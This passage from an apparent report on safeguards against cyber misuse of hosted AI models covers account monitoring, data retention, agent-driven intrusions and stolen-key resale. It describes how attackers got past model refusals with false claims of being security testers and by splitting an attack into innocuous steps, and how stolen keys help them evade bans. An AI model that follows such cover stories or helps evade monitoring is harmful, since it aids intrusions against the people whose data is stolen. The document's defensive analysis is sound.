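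The best-known failure so far involved Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor. According to The Next Web, the group also appears to have used the way Anthropic named its other models to guess where this one was hosted.

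The users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They belonged to a forum that collects information about unreleased AI models and had not used Mythos for cybersecurity, according to a Reuters report published by Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected.

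Nearly all the public details come from Bloomberg's report, and the claim that the group did no hacking comes from a source familiar with the group. Still, the demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, and Anthropic did not deny that it did. The group had been using the model for two weeks when the report appeared, so whatever monitoring was in place had not stopped them.

The group got in through a company that worked for Anthropic, not by posing as a bank or stealing a partner's password. Glasswing's vetting of partners did not cover that company, so selecting trustworthy partners made no difference here. The account-security rules that Anthropic introduced in October apply to the programme's members, so they would not necessarily prevent this kind of access either. To prevent a repeat, Anthropic would have to impose comparable controls on its own contractors and ensure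 that nobody can use a model just by knowing where it is hosted.

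## Monitoring of accounts after the request

Once someone has passed the vetting and the real-time checks, the provider's remaining defence is to monitor what the account does. Because this happens after the model has answered, it can't prevent the first harmful answer, but the provider can still cut short an intrusion that takes days or weeks.

### From a flag to a ban

Automated systems scan stored prompts and outputs and flag the suspicious ones. The provider then counts the flags for each account and, where it can, links accounts that seem to belong to the same person or group. Investigators read the cases that look most serious and decide what to do.

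Some responses burden honest users more than others. A warning is a minor inconvenience, but an attacker who receives one learns that the provider is watching. Asking for proof of identity separates honest users from attackers better, because a genuine penetration tester can usually provide it and someone using a stranger's account usually can't. A provider can also restrict an account without closing it. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to higher-risk accounts, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a security professional's verified access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The most severe response is a ban, after which the provider may alert victims, other companies or the authorities.

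A banned attacker can open a new account, so the provider has to keep monitoring after a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company banned the accounts of a Chinese-speaking espionage group, then set up additional monitoring to find and ban related activity.

Bans also work badly against stolen API keys, because the attacker's requests appear under the key owner's account, and a ban would punish the victim. The provider has to notice that the account is behaving abnormally. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this is difficult without monitoring its traffic.

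### Why an account reveals more than a message

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. It misses nine attacks in ten, so it would be nearly useless for blocking. Over many requests, however, the gap between the two rates becomes informative. If an account sends *n* requests, each with the same independent chance *p* of a flag, the chance of at least three flags is:

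1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½*n*(*n* − 1)*p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²

The three subtracted terms are the chances of getting no flags, one flag and two flags. Over 50 requests, the result is about 89% for an account that sends only malicious requests and 1.4% for one that sends only harmless ones.

Attackers are so rare that even 1.4% of users is far more people than there are attackers. The table below is for a hypothetical million accounts that make 50 requests each, where 1 account in 10,000 is malicious.

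| Flags needed for a review | Malicious accounts reviewed (of 100) | Harmless accounts reviewed (of 999,900) | Share of reviewed accounts that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | about 395,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 89 | about 13,800 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 57 | about 150 | 28% |

With a threshold of three flags, reviewers would look at more than 150 harmless accounts for each malicious one. With a threshold of five, they would look at only about 200 accounts in total, but 43 of the 100 attackers would escape review.

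In practice, flags on the same account are correlated. An honest security researcher sets off the classifier repeatedly for the same reasons. If 10,000 of the harmless accounts belonged to people whose work triggered flags 10% of the time, about 5,700 of them would reach five flags, compared with 57 attackers. No count of flags could separate the two groups, so someone has to read the conversations or check who the users are. Correlated errors can also help attackers, since a classifier that misclassifies one step of a disguised operation may misclassify all the others.

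Counting by account also fails when an attacker uses several, unless the provider stores the data long enough to compare them.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found these accounts. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to analyse.

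The researchers summarised each user's actions and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broader categories, which run from scouting a target to damaging it. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

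Most users wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (moving from one computer to another inside a network). Several traits that investigators often use to judge an attacker correlated only weakly with the risk score. Correlations in the table run from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

| Trait | Relationship with risk |
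|---|---|
| Technical skill | Weak: a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score |
| Number of techniques | Weak: a correlation of 0.27 |
| Chat, API or coding agent | No statistically detectable difference; 80% of users had misused Claude Code |
| Use of Claude for lateral movement | An average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |

The number of techniques a user employed was also a poor indicator of skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. High-risk users stood out because they had Claude do work inside networks they had already broken into, such as stealing passwords or looking for more accounts to take over.

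Even this sign did not fully explain the risk posed by the most dangerous user, a state-sponsored espionage group that scored the maximum of 100. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the same group to argue that developers cannot anticipate, before releasing a model, everything users will build around it. They recommend monitoring after release as one remedy.

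The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, so the increase isn't a reliable measure of how quickly attackers in general became more dangerous.

Part of the link between lateral movement and risk may come from the scoring itself, which gives heavy weight to harmful activities such as lateral movement. The researchers checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking of the top six accounts did not change. A larger limitation for detection is that every account in the study was malicious. Authorised penetration testers also move through networks, and without a comparison group of honest users, nobody can tell from these data how many false alarms would result from using lateral movement as a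 warning sign.

Anthropic nevertheless responded by expanding its classifiers and its probes, which check the model's internal activity, to catch the techniques most associated with high scores. It also began developing ways to detect behaviour that MITRE's catalogue does not yet cover, such as an agent choosing its next move inside a network without asking anyone. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour to the catalogue.

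### Why reviewers need stored conversations

Monitoring of this kind depends on data retention. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some businesses have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider discards the text after processing the request. A classifier can still block a request as it passes, but afterwards the provider's staff can't read what set off a flag or compare it with earlier requests. They also can't check whether the flag was a mistake, which matters to an honest customer who wants to appeal.

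Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, stored traffic can reveal both jailbreaks that use hundreds of slight variations of one prompt and long espionage or extortion campaigns.

Anthropic's staff cannot normally read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the automated systems have flagged it. The company records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The change mattered mainly to businesses, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans.

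### The privacy objection

Anthropic predicted in its risk report that data retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*).

Customers object partly because they have made promises to other people. Banks, hospitals and law firms work under rules about who may see certain records, and a provider that stores those records becomes another company they have to vet and audit. Others fear for their trade secrets. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) quotes an anonymous business adviser who described an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train models on business customers' data without permission, but some security specialists told Forlini that providers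 might learn from it in subtler ways.

Forlini also found companies looking at open-weight models, which they could run themselves without the developer monitoring their use. Companies that leave over privacy are unlikely to be attackers, but they would lose the protection that monitoring gives customers whose credentials are stolen.

A more general objection comes from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which points out that checking every request affects users' privacy far more directly than the controls governments have so far placed on training, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

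### Storage that the customer controls

In August, OpenAI responded to the dispute by proposing a compromise. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting the company's staff read the requests. Anthropic later announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers.

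| Arrangement | Where the prompts and outputs are | What the provider's staff can read | Who investigates a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud host | Conversations opened through controlled, logged access | Anthropic |
| Zero retention | Discarded by the provider | Nothing | The customer, from any records it keeps |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage | No prompts or outputs | The customer |
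| Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert | The customer, which may share the content with OpenAI |

"Zero retention" has come to mean that the provider keeps no readable copy. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, OpenAI's software encrypts a conversation if a classifier flags it or it comes up in a sample, then saves it in the customer's storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are.

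OpenAI began introducing its system in late September, and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. Anthropic's system sends the customer a "Safety Case" that describes a suspected threat but contains no prompts or responses. In the meantime, Anthropic has let some customers use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. It may withdraw this arrangement, for instance in response to misuse (Anthropic, *Covered Models*).

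In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position. Gogia adds that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer.

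That division suits a bank whose employee misuses a model or whose API key has leaked, because the bank wants to stop the misuse and its security team already has permission to read the records. The division works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then reviews its own alerts. Ansari similarly concludes that safeguards on hosted models are ready for use only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capabilities.

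OpenAI can still act against an account with zero retention based on an alert's category and severity, although it has less evidence that the alert is correct. It also reserves the right to end zero retention for a specific customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. Because the notice gives the customer a chance to stop any misuse before its traffic becomes readable, this power may be more useful for preventing further misuse than for uncovering past misuse.

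An organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with zero retention for internal work. That would weaken monitoring in the Red Team tier, where Anthropic depends mainly on vetting and monitoring.

Encryption does not solve every problem with monitoring accounts. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that technical guarantees about who can access data are stronger than written policies alone, but he lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the problems that remain open.

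### How providers share what they find

An account ban applies only to the services of the company that issues it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that malicious users rarely use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models at different stages of their work, so each provider may see only part of an operation. In addition to the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on vulnerabilities, Anthropic says it regularly shares technical traces and investigators' findings with partners in government and industry.

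Victims need different information, such as which password an intruder stole. After banning accounts associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, Anthropic contacted authorities, industry partners and victims to help them deal with the threat. It also contributed results from the 832-account study to the telecoms company Verizon's annual data-breach report, which reaches security teams that may never read an AI developer's publications.

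Providers also use information from outside sources to investigate accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025), a case study on phishing, described banning ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. The email address used to register at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In OpenAI's case study of Korean-language accounts, the link came from a public report by another security firm, Trellix. Investigators also connected some Russian-speaking users to criminal groups because, according to OpenAI, the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel.

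In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI similarly matched tactics that a user had described to ChatGPT with activity visible online. Such a match is stronger evidence than a classifier's flag, because a user who writes about an attack might be inventing it, while a matching email address or a real campaign is hard to explain otherwise. But the method works only if the attacker has left traces elsewhere.

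Anthropic's September 2026 report includes technical details, such as internet addresses the attackers used, that other companies can search for in their own records. It also links one Russian espionage operation to a July report by Microsoft's threat researchers, who had described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. A developer can see an attacker's prompts, while a company like Microsoft can see attacks on its customers, so two reports together can reveal more of an operation than either could alone.

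These reports are a poor guide to how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and a provider can describe only the attackers it has found. Investigators may also have less to share when customers store the evidence in their own accounts, under their own encryption keys. The provider can then warn other companies that something happened, but it needs the customer's help to explain what.

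## How attackers have used AI agents despite the safeguards

Refusals and classifiers work best when a request reveals what the user wants. A question typed to a chatbot often does, but an agent's requests can reveal much less. Since late 2025, Anthropic and Google have published several cases in which attackers had agents carry out much of an intrusion. Anthropic noticed the first of these attacks only after it had begun.

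### Why agents are harder to police than chat

An agent can send thousands of requests in an afternoon, while a person chatting with a model might send a few dozen messages. Most of the text in the agent's requests may come from files and the results of earlier commands, not from the user. Agents also break large goals into small steps. Reading a settings file or testing a login is a normal part of running a network, so a classifier that checks only that step has little basis for blocking it.

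An attacker can keep the aim and the list of targets out of the conversation and give the model only what it needs for the next step, so the provider may never see the overall plan. Anyone reviewing the stored conversations then has to infer the aim from the steps. The same problem limits Anthropic's self-assessment method, because Claude can judge only what is in the conversation.

Some steps do look like hacking. For those, the attacker can claim to be a security company testing a client's network, and the model cannot check whether this is true.

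None of these features is suspicious by itself, because honest programmers' agents also divide up large jobs, work in parallel and keep notes between sessions. Blocking these features would block much of what customers pay for, so a provider has to work out an operation's purpose from fragments of it.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

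People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the main transitions, such as the move from scouting to breaking in, and made the final decisions about which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

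Claude's training to refuse harmful requests was the first safeguard to fail. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

Monitoring eventually detected the campaign after the model's refusals had failed to stop it. Anthropic says the attack was detected because the activity was sustained. At its peak the group was sending thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic at first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error a day later.) Over the next ten days, investigators banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic does not give the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran before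 it was detected.

Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How autonomous the campaign was

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. He added that the attackers had used only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect.

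CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports a milder criticism from Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Easterly credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the model's output was.

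Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Anthropic's September 2026 report did publish such indicators, so Beaumont's objection applies less to the later cases.

Klein also conceded that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. The 80–90% figure covers tactical work once the system was running and leaves out much of the preparation. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests but did not publish the data others would need to check it. The individual intrusions can fairly be called "largely autonomous", but the campaign as a whole still needed skilled people. Klein thought it would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

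Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group with access to private models would choose an American one whose developer was likely to detect the activity. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The cases from 2026 make this explanation less necessary, because other espionage groups kept using Claude with no obvious wish for publicity. They may have used it because it worked well.

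Some groups have done what Saade expected. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a China-linked group that attacked US medical facilities and ran a local model on cloud systems it had broken into, so no AI developer could refuse the group's requests or ban its account.

### Two espionage operations in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers in every class it investigated, from state espionage services to lone individuals, using the same approach as GTG-1002. Two of the espionage cases in its report from that month differ in who the attackers were and how much of the work they left to the model.

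Public reports link the first group, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established Russian espionage group, and Anthropic's evidence is consistent with those reports. The second group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university in the province.

| | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies | About 50 organisations in education, retail, energy, healthcare, finance and other fields, including government agencies in several regions |
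| Results | Stole email from at least eight organisations, technology from a drone supplier, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority | Stole student data from an education company and citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency; entered a retailer's live systems; found unknown flaws in a major security product |
| What people still decided | Which targets to attack, and when to revise the agents' instructions | What to build, how to use the results, and when to take part in an intrusion directly |
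| How access ended | Anthropic states only that it disrupted the activity, as in every case | Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity |

GTG-20006 was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. It also spent several days studying a stolen software kit for a drone's vision system, and learned about suppliers and an unannounced product from it. The group targeted individuals too, including at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

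The group used Claude at every stage, and some of its data collection ran on a schedule with nobody involved. Anthropic warns that once security products detect such a group's malware, the group could, at least in theory, replace it faster than defenders can learn to recognise the new version. Replacing detected malware used to take an espionage group time and skilled labour, and it takes less of both if a model does the work.

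GTG-10007 ran several lines of work in parallel, some of which continued while its members were away. In one, it searched for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. Models overstate their findings, so some of these may not be real. However, Anthropic reports that the group used its own test environment to confirm the flaws in the security product.

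Anthropic argues from cases like these that one can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication who is behind it. The two students seem to support this, but they were not complete beginners. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The group's purpose is less clear than that of GTG-20006. It scouted foreign governments and collected material that matched Chinese state intelligence priorities, but its members carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a sponsor.

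Comparing the two groups also shows that autonomy is a poor measure of danger. A person made each targeting decision for GTG-20006, and it still stole the identity records of hundreds of thousands of people. Anthropic reports that in several of the most serious compromises it found, a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper and lets one operator attack more victims at once. A safeguard that detected only unattended agents would miss some of the worst cases.

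Neither case study gives the time between the group's first misuse of Claude and the end of its access. That figure would be one of the most useful for judging Anthropic's monitoring, because both groups stole data before the company stopped them.

### Which Claude models the attackers used

The cyber cases in the September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story on WDBO, notes one exception in the report as a whole, a case of illicit distillation.

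Anthropic points to the additional safeguards on these models, which greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The finding is consistent with that explanation, but there are other possible reasons for it. Fable was publicly available for only about two of the nine months, and Mythos was available only to selected organisations. Fable also passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so an attacker who tried Fable may have ended up using Opus 4.8 instead. The finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

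### What Google found

Google's threat researchers learn about attacks from misuse of Gemini and from helping hacked companies, so their evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that attackers were using AI to scout targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. It described its findings as early indicators and proofs of concept.

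In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected China-linked attacker had used agents against a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The agents looked for flaws and checked them with little human oversight. Google also found attackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a research project to explain their requests, much as GTG-1002 had done with Claude.

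The same report describes a case in which the agent's requests came from malware on a victim's phone. The malware sent Gemini a description of the screen and used the answers to choose what to tap next. It gave Gemini a harmless-sounding role to get past the safety filters. Google disabled the operation's assets and found no apps containing the malware in its Play store. Because the malware needed Gemini while it was running, cutting off access could disable part of the malware as well as the attacker's account.

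In a criminal case that Google described in September, an attacker took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials, according to ITPro. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, which ITPro does not name, and the agents fixed problems without waiting for a person. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several of the campaigns described in its September report by disabling accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to improve its models' safety systems.

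A provider that took a day to review a flag would have been too late to stop this campaign. The investigators of GTG-1002 had ten days in which they could still ban accounts and warn victims. To stop a six-hour attack, a provider needs checks that catch it during the conversation, or an automated system that suspends the account without waiting for an investigator.

In November, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its researchers had found an exposed server with an AI system that could attack computers whose owners had not yet installed security updates. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the system could do this without a hacker directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, though Google did not say how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

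*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's claim that Russian-speaking hackers used the system to carry out the first fully automated AI attack. A year earlier, Anthropic had described GTG-1002's campaign as the first large-scale attack without substantial human intervention. The two claims are compatible, because GTG-1002's operators approved each escalation and the newer system could proceed without approval. A fully automated attack can still involve human choices. Matthews notes evidence that the newer system's operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

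The November case is strong evidence that attackers now run autonomous systems, but weaker evidence about hosted models' safeguards, because such a system could also run on an open-weight model. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were still mostly exploiting known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale. Installing updates promptly therefore protects against these attacks whichever model the attackers use.

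### How providers have responded

Providers have responded to agents by checking whole tasks, restricting suspicious accounts and looking for patterns of behaviour. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers, began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early and started developing new ways to investigate large, widely distributed operations. OpenAI also assesses risk across an entire operation.

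A provider that analyses messages together can find a pattern that no single message contains, but only in the messages it receives. If an attacker uses a different company's model for each stage of an intrusion, each provider may see too little to recognise it.

Stricter limits for suspect accounts, such as the second refusal boundary that OpenAI trained into Astra, make it harder to get an attack past the model by splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The model refuses most dual-use work from these accounts, so it does not have to identify the purpose of each step. But the provider first needs a reason to suspect the account.

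The third approach is to focus more on what agents do than on what users say. GTG-1002 persuaded Claude with a cover story but could not hide the persistence of the attack. An intruder's agent must eventually explore a network, collect passwords or copy data, however the operator describes the work. Anthropic relied on this when it expanded its detection after the study of banned accounts.

Activity on the victim's systems can also help reveal an attack. Otto reports that, according to Google, the new autonomous tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that are easy to notice. The organisation under attack can see many of these traces more easily than the model's provider can, and it knows whether it has authorised a test.

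Behaviour can also be ambiguous, because legitimate security companies use autonomous systems to look for flaws. CyberScoop notes that in 2025 an AI tool from the startup XBOW reached the top of the leaderboards at bug bounty companies such as HackerOne. To a provider, a tool like that might look like an attacker, since both can involve rapid, sustained probing of many companies' systems. Verified access makes them easier to tell apart, because if honest testers have already identified themselves, fewer of the unverified accounts that behave this way will be harmless.

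## Stolen keys and unauthorised resellers

Verified access and account monitoring work best when the person sending a request is the one who opened the account. An attacker can get around both by using someone else's access. Some attackers steal a customer's API key or session token, the temporary credential that keeps a user logged in. Others pay a reseller who doesn't ask what they want the model for. Anthropic reports that access to AI has increasingly become the only goal of several criminal groups.

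Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. The name combines "LLM", short for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, with cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024.

### From a careless customer to an attacker

Thieves often find keys that customers have accidentally left in public code, mobile apps, websites and chatbots. They can also break into a company's systems and take its AI credentials along with its data. They sell the keys to brokers, who supply resellers, who sell access to anyone who pays. Each stolen key works only until someone cancels it or its allowance runs out, so resellers always need more.

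| Link in the chain | What it does | What it gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Exposes a key, or loses it in a break-in | Pays for the thief's requests, and may come under suspicion for them |
| Thief | Collects working keys | Money from a broker, or free use of the model |
| Broker | Buys from thieves and supplies resellers | The difference between the two prices |
| Reseller | Sells access through its own service | Income without the full cost of the model, and sometimes its customers' conversations or passwords |
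| Attacker | Uses the access against new victims | Cheap or free computing under another name |

One group can fill several of these roles, but Mandiant, Google's security business, has started to see criminals specialise, with some obtaining access and others, called "LLM Mixers", pooling it and reselling it to other criminals, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026) described underground markets for stolen AI credentials, based on break-ins that Mandiant investigated.

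Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an earlier campaign with a similar structure, in which three linked groups found, checked and sold access to other people's AI systems. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Because these sessions targeted decoys, they show how actively criminals sought access but not how often they gained it to real systems.

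### What a stolen key gives an attacker

A working key benefits a thief in three ways, which Anthropic calls loot, compute and cover. The thief can sell it in existing criminal markets for stolen credentials, or use it to run requests that the owner pays for and that the provider's records attribute to the owner.

Free computing is more useful to attackers now that they use agents, which send many requests. Muncaster reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. The victims Mandiant helped in 2026 included financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

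These are the highest figures from incidents serious enough for a company to call in outside investigators, so a typical theft probably costs much less. Even so, a monthly bill is a poor way to detect LLMjacking, which can produce a large charge within hours, whereas cryptojacking runs up costs gradually. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking because it is so profitable.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) cites researchers at the security company Symantec, who found that attackers using someone else's access stay anonymous and avoid account bans. A ban would apply to the owner's account, and the attacker could look for another key.

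### Why identity checks don't help

An identity check confirms who opened an account but not who is using its API key, so someone who steals the key benefits from every check the owner passed. If the owner had verified access, the thief might also get the looser safeguards that come with it, which helps explain why Anthropic makes Red Team members turn off their API keys.

The owner's legitimate traffic makes the theft harder to detect. Suppose, as in the earlier example of account monitoring, that a classifier flags 10% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. An account that sends 10,000 harmless requests a day will get about 100 flags, give or take 10. If a thief adds 200 malicious requests, the expected count rises to about 120. Even without the thief, the account would reach 120 by chance on two or three days in a hundred, so a provider monitoring thousands of such accounts would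 see counts this high every day.

A change in an account's behaviour can be a better clue than the number of flags. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) describes systems that learn how each user normally signs in and raise an alert when, for example, someone uses a stolen token from an unusual location. These systems need a stable pattern to compare against, which a company whose own agents work at all hours may not have.

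### A month of attacks on stolen keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks, along with the software companies that serve them. Anthropic, which labels the attacker GTG-50029, reports that the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The attacker's requests to Claude blended in with those of the keys' owners.

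Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and some of the records included people's political opinions. Other stolen material included information about party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' application records, some of them belonging to children.

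The hacktivist also used Claude to build a search service that combined this material with tens of millions of records from other data breaches, including national health identifiers. Anyone on the dark web could use the service to search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. Anthropic attributes the whole platform to one person.

Stricter checks on new customers would not have stopped this campaign, because the hacktivist used keys stolen from existing customers. Either the provider had to detect the misuse in those customers' traffic, or the customers had to notice that someone else was using their keys. Anthropic disrupted the campaign but does not explain which happened.

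### How one break-in pays for the next

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the extortion group whose accounts Anthropic banned, stole AI keys from companies they had broken into for other reasons, then switched their own attack work to those keys. Anthropic reports that they used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued an attack on a non-profit they had already breached.

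Some of the stolen keys came from the victims' software suppliers. A company can therefore lose control of a key it never published, because a supplier was storing it. The affiliates often attacked suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers. In one case they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

They also worked fast. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. By the time a security team cancels a stolen AI key the next morning, the attackers may already have finished attacking their next victim.

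### The attempt to reach an unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group, first targeted hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale. It then turned to the AI industry and tricked one company's automated testing system into revealing the credentials it held, including keys for several providers' models.

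The group used those keys to continue its attack on the company while also attacking unrelated targets. It then went after about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using similar methods. According to Anthropic, the group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen ways to get access, all of which failed.

A key for a released model did not give GTG-50020 access to an unreleased one, so Anthropic's separate restrictions on that model worked against this group. Those restrictions failed in April, when forum members used Mythos Preview through a company that worked for Anthropic. GTG-50020 was also looking for weak points among businesses connected to Anthropic.

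Anthropic says that in all these cases the attackers took keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems. This affects who has to fix the problem, but it makes little difference to the people whose data the attackers stole, because an intruder with a customer's key can use the model just as well as one who broke into Anthropic.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

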